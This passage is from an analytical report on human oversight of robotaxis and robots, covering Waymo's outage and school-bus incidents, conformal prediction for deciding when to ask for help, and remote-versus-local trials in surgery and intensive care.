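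It is less clear how much the number of agents explains why cars waited at junctions. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer and all had happened within one hour, about 58 agents could have handled them. So the requests must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars sent many other requests, or fewer agents were available than Waymo reported in February, or something else delayed the answers.

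Network problems may have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Lightsource quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Hiring more agents does not help when a car's request fails to reach them.

Some of the most serious incidents had other causes. At about 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the electrical substation where the power cut began found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.

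Later a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when its field team would get there. By then someone had to clear the car in person, so the number of remote staff made little difference.

Cars also blocked one another. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, has described lines of Waymo cars in which the first one gets confused and "the rest turn into paperweights". Answering the fifth car in such a line promptly doesn't help while the cars ahead of it are stuck. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing a jam like this may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

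Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests from its cars. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike. This is sensible, since many of the requests were probably unnecessary, but it addresses a cause Waymo already knows about. At the March hearing, the company declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond. It also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, even though it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

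### The Fourth of July

Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks. More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes.

Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Waymo confirmed some cars had run out of battery in the traffic and needed towing, but did not confirm how many. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion.

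Robotaxis were only part of the problem that night. Uber blamed Waymo, its competitor, for blocking key roads. But one city supervisor, who wants the state to consider keeping Waymo's cars off the streets during major events, called them just one ingredient in a "stew of bad things". Barmann (2026), in *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing*, reports that the city's transport agency also apologised and accepted some responsibility.

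Neither Waymo, in its explanation, nor the mayor, in the complaint, blamed a shortage of remote agents. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that night, so a backlog is possible, but more agents could not have recharged a battery or reopened a road. The mayor's letter to the state did mention reports that manual overrides, the controls for people at the scene, "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

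Remote staff might still have helped earlier in the evening by watching the whole fleet, noticing the traffic building up, and keeping cars with low batteries away from the fireworks. One person with the authority to do this might have achieved more than dozens of agents answering questions from individual cars.

### How to choose a ratio

The most detailed guidance on staffing comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. For *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) visited operations centres for driverless vehicles and compared them with similar centres in fields including medicine and aviation. Companies in the industry contributed time and expertise. The researchers conclude that no single ratio suits every centre, and that each should set and test its own.

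In one method, a company measures how much thinking, looking, listening, speaking and physical work the operator's job demands, and how often the total is too much for one person. It then reduces the number of vehicles per operator until overload is acceptably rare. This method can show why people struggle, but someone still has to decide how much overload is acceptable.

In the other method, the company gives each operator more vehicles until failures appear, then sets the ratio near that point. US aviation regulators do something similar with commercial drones. The drone company proposes a number of aircraft per pilot and has to demonstrate that it works across different routes, distances and weather. This method is simpler and more directly relevant to safety. But if a company tests only on ordinary days, a ratio close to the point of failure leaves no spare operators to handle a power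 cut.

Rudin and colleagues also describe a hospital study that compared ratios of four to eight patients per nurse. Eight patients per nurse cost the least and had the highest mortality. They suggest the quality of remote assistance may likewise fall as each person takes on more vehicles. Patients need regular care whether or not they call for it, so the comparison fits monitoring vehicles better than answering their requests.

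For sudden surges, they recommend floating staff, who are trained in several jobs and can be moved to wherever the demand is. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after requests surged, so it would have needed enough floating staff to start within minutes. In the illustrative example, a fleet whose vehicles each make four requests an hour needs at least 30 extra people.

The advice to set ratios for every role, including customer support, is probably the most useful lesson for San Francisco. A company could have plenty of agents to handle its cars' requests for help and still leave a fire dispatcher on hold or an ambulance waiting for a field team.

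Regulators can also set a response time and let the company decide how many people it needs to meet it. Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). This rule would have saved the dispatchers a lot of time in December, but it might not have freed the ambulance, because a company can answer in 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car.

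### Deciding which vehicle comes first

When there are more requests than people to answer them, the order of the answers matters. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

Peng and colleagues have built an experimental AI system that does this for a whole fleet. Each vehicle sends a short description of the nearby road, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. A language model then explains the situation and rates its urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. The descriptions are about 600 times smaller than raw camera images, so a busy network can carry them more easily. The explanation is meant to help the operator understand an unfamiliar scene faster.

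On the researchers' own test data, the system had a 19.9% lower rate of intervention failures than a general-purpose model working from text descriptions. But the bad plans in that data may not match the ways real software goes wrong, because the researchers made them by replacing a human driver's path with a different kind of path, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed.

Like other alerts, the score can reflect only what the vehicle has detected. The model also scores each vehicle separately, so a car waiting at a dark junction might score only 5 even if it is holding up twenty others.

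## Can AI-driven machines be relied on to call for help?

Because people struggle to watch many vehicles for long, most robotaxi companies rely on the vehicle's software to detect when it needs help and request it. Nobody has to watch the vehicle between requests, but remote assistants can't help unless a request reaches them.

Companies use different triggers for requesting human help. May Mobility's staff approve manoeuvres that would take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", according to the company's letter to Markey. Engineers have decided in advance what needs approval, so a request doesn't depend on the software detecting uncertainty. Waymo's vehicles send a request when they meet an ambiguous situation, so their software has to detect the ambiguity. A fixed rule is easier to test, but engineers can only write one for situations they have thought of.

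### How the losses multiply

Suppose the software sends a request in 90% of dangerous situations, people answer 95% of those requests correctly, and 90% of the correct answers arrive in time. The share of dangers caught is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77.

Even if every step works at least nine times in ten, almost a quarter of dangers do not get a correct answer in time. Out of 100 dangers, 10 never trigger a request for help, 4 or 5 get a wrong answer, and 8 or 9 get a correct answer too late. These rates are illustrative, because the companies do not publish real ones.

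The 10 dangers that trigger no request are confident errors, in which the software is wrong but calculates little uncertainty. Even if assistants answered every request instantly and correctly, the system would catch only 90% of dangers, and a company cannot catch the rest by hiring more assistants or training them better.

Late answers do less harm if the vehicle can stop somewhere safe before it sends the question. If it could always do this, the share caught would rise to about 86%.

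The rates also have to be specific to dangerous situations. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 questions, 10 of which involve real danger. An assistant who always replied that the way was clear would be right 99% of the time and miss every danger. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time and reviews a sample of their work, and Tesla audits help requests at random. A random sample of 100 of those questions would include only one dangerous case on average, so a company has to review dangerous cases separately to learn how well its staff handle them.

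Dangerous cases are probably harder than average. A scene that confuses the software, such as a bus half hidden behind a lorry, may also confuse the person watching the video.

### The Austin school bus

The wrong answer in Austin on 12 January 2026 is the best documented failure of this kind. NTSB has published a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 am, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. A Waymo vehicle with nobody inside was coming the other way. It was the first to stop, and Texas law required it to stay there.

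After three cars had passed the bus in the lane beside it, the Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo vehicle before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

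The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the assistant's mistake. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence. The assistant probably did, because they were working in Michigan rather than at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the only possible replies were yes and no, an assistant who recognised the bus but could not make out the lights had no good way to reply.

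The prompt also left out what the vehicle would do after each answer. "Yes" would have kept it where it was, while "No" sent it past the bus. Asking "Is it legal to pass this bus now?" would have made the consequence obvious. Waymo could also ask about the lights and the stop arms separately, and keep the vehicle stopped if the assistant replies "can't tell". More questions take longer to answer, but holding up an empty car with a wrong "Yes" would have been far less serious than a wrong "No", which could have killed a child.

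Because the consequences are so unequal, it might make sense to require two assistants to agree before the vehicle moves. If each wrongly replied "No" 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 400 cases. But their mistakes would be related, because they would be looking at the same video and might both assume that the signals were off after watching four cars go past.

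Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. How much doubt it casts depends on the kind of advice. Waymo told Markey that it checks with every software release that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths. In Austin, though, the assistant gave the vehicle information rather than a path, and no object was blocking the lane.

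The vehicle would presumably have braked for a child it had detected, so the case doesn't show that a Waymo vehicle would drive into something on an assistant's advice. But the law makes traffic stop for school buses because a child may run out from a place that no driver or sensor can see. The case shows that one wrong answer from an assistant can remove a legal precaution like this, even if the vehicle rejects unsafe paths.

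Waymo handles suspected collisions more cautiously. The vehicle asks a person to confirm the collision, but pulls over whether or not anyone does. With the school bus prompt, the vehicle was already safely stopped, and the person's answer let it drive on. Waymo could instead keep the vehicle stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm, and refer any disagreement to a more senior assistant. A vehicle that mistook a road sign for a stop arm would then wait longer, but that seems acceptable.

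### When no question is sent

By late January 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year (Carrier Management, 2026). In one case, a vehicle stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

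Waymo had already found a software problem that contributed to its vehicles slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It updated the software on 17 November 2025, said it believed the vehicles now did better than human drivers around school buses, and issued a formal recall in December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

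Waymo has not published how many of these incidents involved a remote assistant. Where the software decided that the vehicle could go without calling for help, it made a confident error that no assistant had a chance to correct. Waymo says that none of the incidents caused a collision and that its vehicles safely pass thousands of school buses every week, so such errors may be rare. Rare errors do less harm overall, but they also give engineers fewer examples from which to find the cause.

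A company can guard against a known weakness without relying on the software to recognise it. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. He adds that the company could also have put safety drivers in the vehicles. Either measure would have cost Waymo more than remote assistance, but suspending service would have kept its vehicles from passing school buses during those hours, whether or not the software could recognise its errors.

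### How a robot can decide when to ask

Software needs a rule for when it is uncertain enough to ask for help. It could ask whenever the most likely option has a probability below a fixed cut-off, such as 80%, but this is unreliable if the model's probabilities are wrong. For example, options it rates at 80% may be right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids this problem by setting the cut-off based on how the model performed on examples with known answers.

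In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to build KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal one could start a fire. A large language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

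The cut-off comes from a calibration procedure:

1. Collect *n* example tasks for which people have identified the correct action.
2. Give each example a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct action. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
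4. In a new situation, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The remaining set then contains the correct action with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided the new situation comes from the same source as the examples. In that case, its score is equally likely to land at any position among all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model leaves more actions in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

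For example, with 19 calibration tasks and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%. If the model then gives 50% to the plastic bowl, 38% to the metal bowl and 12% to doing nothing, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

Tech Briefs' *How Do You Make a Robot Smarter?* describes a case in which KnowNo did not need to ask for help. The robot was told that there was an apple and a dirty sponge, that "it" was rotten, and to dispose of it. The model gave composting the apple a much higher probability than any other action, so only that action remained.

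With a stricter guarantee, the robot asks more questions. At an error rate of 5%, the position is 19, which is the worst score. If that score is 0.90, the robot keeps every action above 10%, so all three options for the bowl remain. At 1%, the position is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples, and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. Collecting that many examples is feasible for a household robot but could take years for rare dangers.

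### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee is an average over all situations. If 1% of situations are dangerous, a robot could leave out the correct action in every one of them and still meet a 99% guarantee. To guarantee anything about dangerous situations, engineers would have to calibrate on those separately, which again requires enough examples.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits confident errors but doesn't eliminate them. With a 10% error rate, the correct action may be missing from the set one time in ten. In some of those cases the set contains only one action, which is wrong, and the robot carries it out without asking for help.

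The new situation must also resemble the calibration examples closely enough that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A robot calibrated in one kitchen loses its guarantee if it moves to another or gets a new version of its model. Conditions can also change within the same kitchen. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that objects move, grippers wear and sensors drift out of calibration as a robot practises.

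Each decision in a longer task also depends on the ones before it, so the steps are not interchangeable. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore calibrates whole sequences instead of single steps. This dependence also matters in navigation, where *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction.

Finally, *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo assumes the person always answers correctly. That assumption is hard to defend after Austin. If a robot with a 90% guarantee asks for help half the time, and people get 5% of the answers wrong, the guarantee falls to 87.5%. The paper therefore aims to generate questions that are efficient and easy to answer.

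Another recent paper, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tries to reduce unnecessary questions by separating uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about whether the robot can do it. The software predicts the result of each movement the robot might make and describes it in words. Suppose the person may want a block in the left hole, but every movement the robot comes up with puts it in the right one. A model that only compared these movements with each other might become confident because they all have the same result. Considering the person's possible intentions separately made the model less overconfident in such cases. The robot asked for help less often, and its sets of possible answers still usually contained the correct one.

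*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) uses conformal prediction to find the object a person means. The robot keeps every part of the image that could show the object and checks these with the person until it finds the right one. The researchers chose the acceptable risk by hand. A person always has to make this choice, because calibration data cannot show how many mistakes are acceptable.

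### Robots that turn instructions into movement

KnowNo picks from a short list of actions described in words. Many newer robots instead run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, often a short sequence at a time. This makes it harder to know when the robot should ask for help.

One reason is that the tasks are open-ended. "Tidy the table" has many acceptable results, so engineers cannot easily mark one action as correct for calibration. A robot sold to thousands of households will also work in homes unlike any in its calibration examples.

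People also find it harder to check what the robot is about to do. Anyone can understand a robotaxi's planned path when it is drawn on the street. But a robot arm's planned joint movements for the next half second don't show whether it will put the cup it is holding in the cupboard or the bin. Another model can describe the expected result in words, but the description may be wrong.

Small errors can also add up. Luo and colleagues give the example of a gripper that drifts slightly off an object. The robot may then be in a position that none of its training demonstrations covered, and its model may not produce a good movement from there. No single step looks like a large mistake, so there is no obvious moment to call for help.

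Contact with objects and people happens too fast for a remote operator to help. Suppose an arm moves at 25 centimetres per second and the operator needs 0.8 seconds to see a problem and respond, including 0.3 seconds of delay. The arm travels 20 centimetres in that time. If a controller inside the robot reacts in 10 milliseconds, the arm travels only 2.5 millimetres. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the software after a mistake, but this does not undo physical damage such as a broken glass or an injured hand.

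### How often they fail, and who notices

Recent robots still fail often. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained robots on four real-world object-handling tasks, with people correcting the robots' mistakes. The trained robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts. If failures were independent, a robot with a 95% success rate would succeed 20 times in a row only about 36% of the time, and one with an 80% success rate would do so about 1% of the time.

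Most failures of this kind are harmless in a laboratory, and the rates are little guide to how often other tasks would fail. Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 2026 in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* and concluded that robots can work within set limits, but that researchers have not shown them to be reliable when left unattended in the open world.

Success rates can also hide mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found that robots trained to recover from errors often made a mistake, corrected it, and repeated the cycle. An attempt counts as a success even if the robot dropped the object twice along the way, which may not matter with a wooden block but would with a full cup of tea.

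To call for help in time, the robot has to detect a failure while it is happening. An automatic check can miss whatever its sensors do not measure. Zhu and Cai argue that the check should compare the state of the world with the goal, instead of relying on a model to evaluate its own work. A model that evaluates its own work may miss a failure because of the same mistake that caused it.

Researchers are developing several ways to detect when a robot needs help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a VLA model's outputs as it runs to generate requests for help, and *SentryVLA* (2026) combines uncertainty about the next movement with monitoring of the robot's state. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when a person should take over. They labelled moments when a person had stepped in as trouble and contrasted them with moments from normal operation. The detector learns from human judgement,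 but it has no examples of the failures that people missed.

HELP also includes a model that estimates from video how far a task has progressed, including when it is going backwards. On 3,515 recordings kept out of training, its estimates were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 12.4 for the best alternative tested. This is good evidence that software can recognise setbacks on video. But the model reviews each attempt after it has ended, to choose training data, so the result does not show that software can spot a failure early enough to prevent damage.

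### Who can stop the robot

If the model cannot reliably recognise its own mistakes, something simpler has to limit the damage. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, who works at Panasonic, argues that engineers should treat a VLA model's output "as a proposal, not a command". He divides the work between three layers of computers.

| Layer | Main work | Time scale | Authority |
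|---|---|---|---|
| Distant data centre | Plans long tasks and learns from the whole fleet | Seconds to days | May propose plans |
| Computers at the site | Propose short movements and check them | Milliseconds to seconds | Can approve, change or reject proposals |
| Controller in the robot | Runs the motors, avoids collisions and limits force | Microseconds to tens of milliseconds | Has the final say over movement and can always stop |

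Each proposal would state the goal, the limits on speed and force, and how certain the robot is about its surroundings. It would also expire after a set time, for example 500 milliseconds, so the robot never acts on an old plan. Robotaxi companies could put a similar time limit on an assistant's answers, after which the vehicle would have to check again.

Ando's proposals can also require a person's approval. A company could require it for every task that involves heat, blades or medicines. Like May Mobility's rule, this would catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence, because approval would be required regardless. People would then judge goals and unusual cases, while the controller handled anything that needs a reaction within milliseconds.

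This division of labour is sensible, but Ando presents it as a roadmap and does not test it on robots. It also has two weaknesses. A controller that checks only force and speed cannot detect that the task itself is a mistake, so it could let a robot gently put the metal bowl in the microwave. Stopping is also not always safe. A two-legged robot may fall over if it freezes in the middle of a step, and a robot pressing on someone's hand should let go rather than hold still. Designers have to work out a safe state for each robot and task, as they do for vehicles.

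On-board limits will matter more as it gets easier to connect AI models to machines. Zhu and Cai describe the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, as a common software layer that would let AI agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. A general-purpose model could then control a machine its developers had never tested it with. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button does not prove that people have effective control. Someone still has to notice the problem and press the button in time.

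### Twelve robots and two people

In the HELP project, run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two people shared the work of supervising twelve robots at the same time. One was a remote operator, whom Zhai and colleagues call the Teleoperator, and the other was a Floor Operator who worked among the robots.

The Floor Operator watched the robots directly. If a robot seemed about to fail, the Floor Operator pressed a key on a small Bluetooth keyboard, which made the robot drop its planned movements and alerted the Teleoperator. The prediction model could trigger the same alert. The Teleoperator then saw that robot's camera feed in a virtual reality headset and used hand controls to move the robot until it recovered.

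Only the Floor Operator could put objects back, and the robot locked itself after an attempt so that this person could safely reach in and rearrange them. The Floor Operator often set up situations in which the robots had failed before, to collect more useful training data. By watching many robots for long periods, the Floor Operator also learned when the model was likely to go wrong.

The Teleoperator's advantage was skill. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator had to slow the arm down at the right moment and lift the tube high enough to clear the hole. Learning to do this consistently took weeks or months. The Teleoperator could use that skill on any of the twelve robots from one desk, without walking between them. The software also helped control the robots when commands arrived late or got lost.

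The arrangement worked well for training, with the robots completing 1.7 to 4.2 times as much work in a given time as before. But Zhai and colleagues' controlled comparison was of the software that selects training data, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work between two people.

HELP is also only indirect evidence about safe supervision. The team wanted robots to fail so that they could learn from the failures, whereas a care home would not want failures. HELP also had two people for twelve robots, which is far fewer machines per person than at Waymo, although Waymo's assistants do not have to watch the vehicles or tidy up after them.

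Even so, the team did not rely on the robots to call for help. A person in the room could stop a robot at any moment, and the prediction model learned from that person's decisions. With enough examples, such a model might take over more of the monitoring. But it would have only the robot's own sensor data, and a person nearby may have stopped the robot because of a scraping noise or a wobbling table that its cameras didn't record.

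## How does remote work compare with on-site work where both have been tried?

In the HELP project, the remote operator and the person among the robots did different jobs, so comparing them can't show which was better placed. A fair comparison needs the same job done both ways. The closest evidence is one small randomised trial in surgery. The larger trials in intensive care were designed to answer a different question, and the evidence for aircraft and mine trucks comes mostly from accident records.

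### Operating from another city

A surgeon who operates with a robot sits at a console even when the patient is in the same room. The surgeon watches a magnified picture from inside the body and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements. Telesurgery moves the console to another building or city. The surgeon loses much less by this than a driver who leaves the car to drive it remotely, because the surgeon was already working through a screen.

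*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial to compare remote and local surgery, run at five Chinese hospitals. The trial enrolled 72 patients who needed a cancerous prostate or part of a kidney removed. Half were randomly assigned to a surgeon in another city, 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and half to a surgeon at their own hospital. An operation counted as a success if it went to plan, with no obvious injury to large blood vessels or nearby organs, no switch to another method and no postponement because of faulty equipment.

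Nine patients withdrew, most because they preferred an established American robot to the Chinese one in the trial. All 32 of the remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure occurred because equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, a fault unrelated to the surgeon's location. That operation took place three days later.

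Wang and colleagues estimated that the success rate was 2 percentage points higher with remote surgery, after filling in likely results for the patients who had withdrawn. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 3 points lower and 15 points higher (the 95% credible interval). Blood loss, complications and recovery were also similar. The team concluded that remote surgery was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had chosen in advance.

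That margin was wide, at 10 percentage points. The researchers expected at least 98% of operations to succeed, so the failure rate could have risen from 2% to almost 12% without crossing it. They had no earlier trial to guide them, and they considered clinical reports in which the American robot's success rate ranged from 79.2% to 96.5%. The margin is defensible for a first trial, but few patients would accept it for a routine operation.

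The trial was also too small to rule out occasional failures. Even if one in 11 remote operations went wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of 32 successes in a row. The lower limit of 3 points depends heavily on the statistical model because the trial had only one failure. A standard calculation (Newcombe's method) from the raw counts of the 63 completed cases gives a limit of about 8 points, which is still inside the margin, but not by much.

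The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which patients had remote surgery. This probably did not bias the main result, because the criteria were fixed in advance and the judgments could be checked against video recordings. Bias could more easily explain why the remote surgeons rated their workload much lower than the local surgeons did, at 29 against 48 on a 100-point scale. At least one researcher was also affiliated with the robot's manufacturer.

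### A very good connection

The hospitals in the trial used dedicated lines from two telecommunications companies instead of an ordinary internet connection, and engineers inspected the lines before each operation. The average round-trip network delay was 20 to 48 ms, depending on the route.

The surgeon's total delay was longer, because the video also has to be encoded and displayed. Tai, Wang and colleagues measured these delays in 18 operations with the same model of robot (*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, 2025). The network took 38 ms on average, encoding and decoding took 20 ms, and display took 21 ms. Without the robot's response time, the total was about 80 ms, well below the delays at which remote driving gets worse.

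Surgeons have also operated over slower links. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* (Aksakal, Soputro and colleagues, 2026) identifies six reports of remote prostate treatment, covering seven patients. One surgeon removed a prostate over a 5G link with an average round trip of 140 ms and a peak of 464 ms. All seven procedures went well, but hospitals are more likely to publish a first success than a first failure, and seven patients are too few to estimate the risk. The trial therefore supports remote surgery over fast, steady links, but how much worse a link could be before results suffered remains unknown.

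### The second surgeon

In each of the 32 remote operations, a local surgeon stood by in the patient's operating room and could take over the robot from a backup console, but never had to. Assistants and nurses worked at the table as usual.

The backup surgeon was needed in a smaller series in Brazil. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations in February and March 2026, in which surgeons in São Paulo operated on patients in a hospital about 5 km away. Near the end of the first operation, a cable came loose on the patient's side and disconnected the console from the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes without harm to the patient. In the fourth operation, the hospital briefly lost power, and a battery supply kept the robot running.

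The wide-area network kept working throughout both incidents, so a better one would not have prevented either. Artifon and colleagues sensibly conclude that hospitals should check and duplicate the local cables and connectors as carefully as the wide-area network. Their protocol also required a bedside surgeon who could complete the whole operation alone.

This requirement limits what telesurgery can achieve. A specialist can operate on a patient who would otherwise have to travel, but each operation occupies two surgeons instead of one. The results from China and Brazil apply least to hospitals with no surgeon able to take over, although those hospitals have the most to gain from telesurgery.

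In some operations the people on site do even more. *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues, 2026) searched for comparisons of remote and local surgery published by August 2025, before the Chinese trial appeared. Only one of 5,737 records qualified, a study of 160 patients with broken pelvises. Experts in Beijing planned where the screws should go and positioned the robot's arm in Foshan, more than 2,000 km away. Local surgeons then inserted the guide pins and screws by hand.

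Patients in the remote group lost slightly less blood and had slightly shorter incisions. But the researchers used old records instead of assigning patients at random, and only the remote group had the Beijing experts in addition to the local team. The extra expertise may explain the better results. The study is better evidence for dividing an operation between two places than for doing all of it from a distance, since the local team, who could feel the bone, did the steps that depend most on touch.

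### Remote specialists in intensive care

The largest trial of remote medical supervision found no benefit. TELESCOPE (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) randomly assigned 15 of 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals to receive help from a remote intensive care specialist. Every weekday the specialist joined the local team by video, discussed the patients and recommended treatment. These 15 units also got treatment protocols and a monthly performance review. The other 15 carried on as before.

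Critical Care Reviews gives a trial's results for 15,230 patients. Those in units with remote help stayed 8.1 days on average, compared with 7.1 days in the other units. After adjustment for differences between the groups, stays were 8.2% longer with remote help (95% confidence interval from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer). About four in ten patients in each group died in hospital, and the adjusted odds of death were 0.93 times as high with remote help (0.78 to 1.12). The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

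The specialists made 151,723 recommendations, nearly five per visit, and the local staff accepted 74% of them. But the visits took place on only 68% of the eligible days, and there were none at weekends. Nearly three quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when the researchers shared COVID-19 protocols with both groups. Sharing these may have made the groups more alike.

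Another explanation is that some units may not have had enough staff or resources to benefit from the advice, as Adriano Pereira, one of the trial's leaders, suggested in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024). A specialist on a screen can recommend that a patient start breathing without the ventilator, but someone at the bedside has to watch the patient while it happens. A patient who is ready to leave the unit also has to stay if no other ward has a free bed.

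TELESCOPE compared remote specialist advice added to local care with local care alone. It does not show that a remote specialist is worse than one in the room, because testing that would have required a third group of units with a specialist on site doing the same rounds, and the researchers excluded units that already had such rounds. The trial also does not support replacing bedside staff with remote ones, because every unit kept its own doctors and nurses.

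The Brazilian specialists gave plenty of advice and the staff accepted most of it, yet the patients did not measurably benefit. Response times and acceptance rates measure how well an advice service runs, not whether it improves results. Robotaxi companies that defend remote assistance by citing how quickly their staff respond would still have to measure whether their vehicles do better because of it.

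### Why earlier studies looked better

Many earlier studies found large benefits from remote intensive care. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with more than two million patients. Only three were randomised. Most of the others compared a unit before and after it introduced remote care, so other improvements over the same period could have made remote care look more effective than it was.

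Six of the non-randomised studies reported suitably adjusted death rates in intensive care. Three of the six found lower death rates with remote care, and in one of these the odds of death were 63% lower. None of the three randomised trials found a reduction in deaths.

Randomised trials can also compare unlike groups of patients. In a German trial by Marx and colleagues, the death rate was more than twice as high with remote care, but the patients who received it were much sicker. After adjustment for this, the odds of death were 1.28 times as high (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.79), so the difference may be due to chance. Another German trial, in the Berlin area, found no clear difference in deaths. Remote care did lead hospitals in that trial to follow recommended practice more closely, according to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*.

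Remote care may work better when the remote doctor can give orders. A 2021 meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues linked this authority to lower mortality and shorter stays. That would fit TELESCOPE's result, since its specialists could only advise. But most of the studies available for such an analysis were not randomised, and hospitals that give a remote doctor authority may differ from others in many ways.

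Pscheidl and colleagues found no further randomised trials up to late September 2025. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to TELESCOPE that ran in 25 Brazilian units until January 2026. The trial has not yet reported results. Its remote team added nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, and its managers met the hospital's leaders regularly to deal with problems such as staff shortages. These changes respond directly to the suspicion that a doctor's advice was not enough. Each unit still had to have doctors and nurses on site around the clock, so this trial also didn't test whether remote staff could replace them.

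### Military drones

The US Air Force has flown large drones alongside crewed aircraft for decades and counts serious accidents in both. The most serious category, Class A, covers accidents that kill or permanently disable someone or cause damage above a threshold, which was $2.5 million in 2023.

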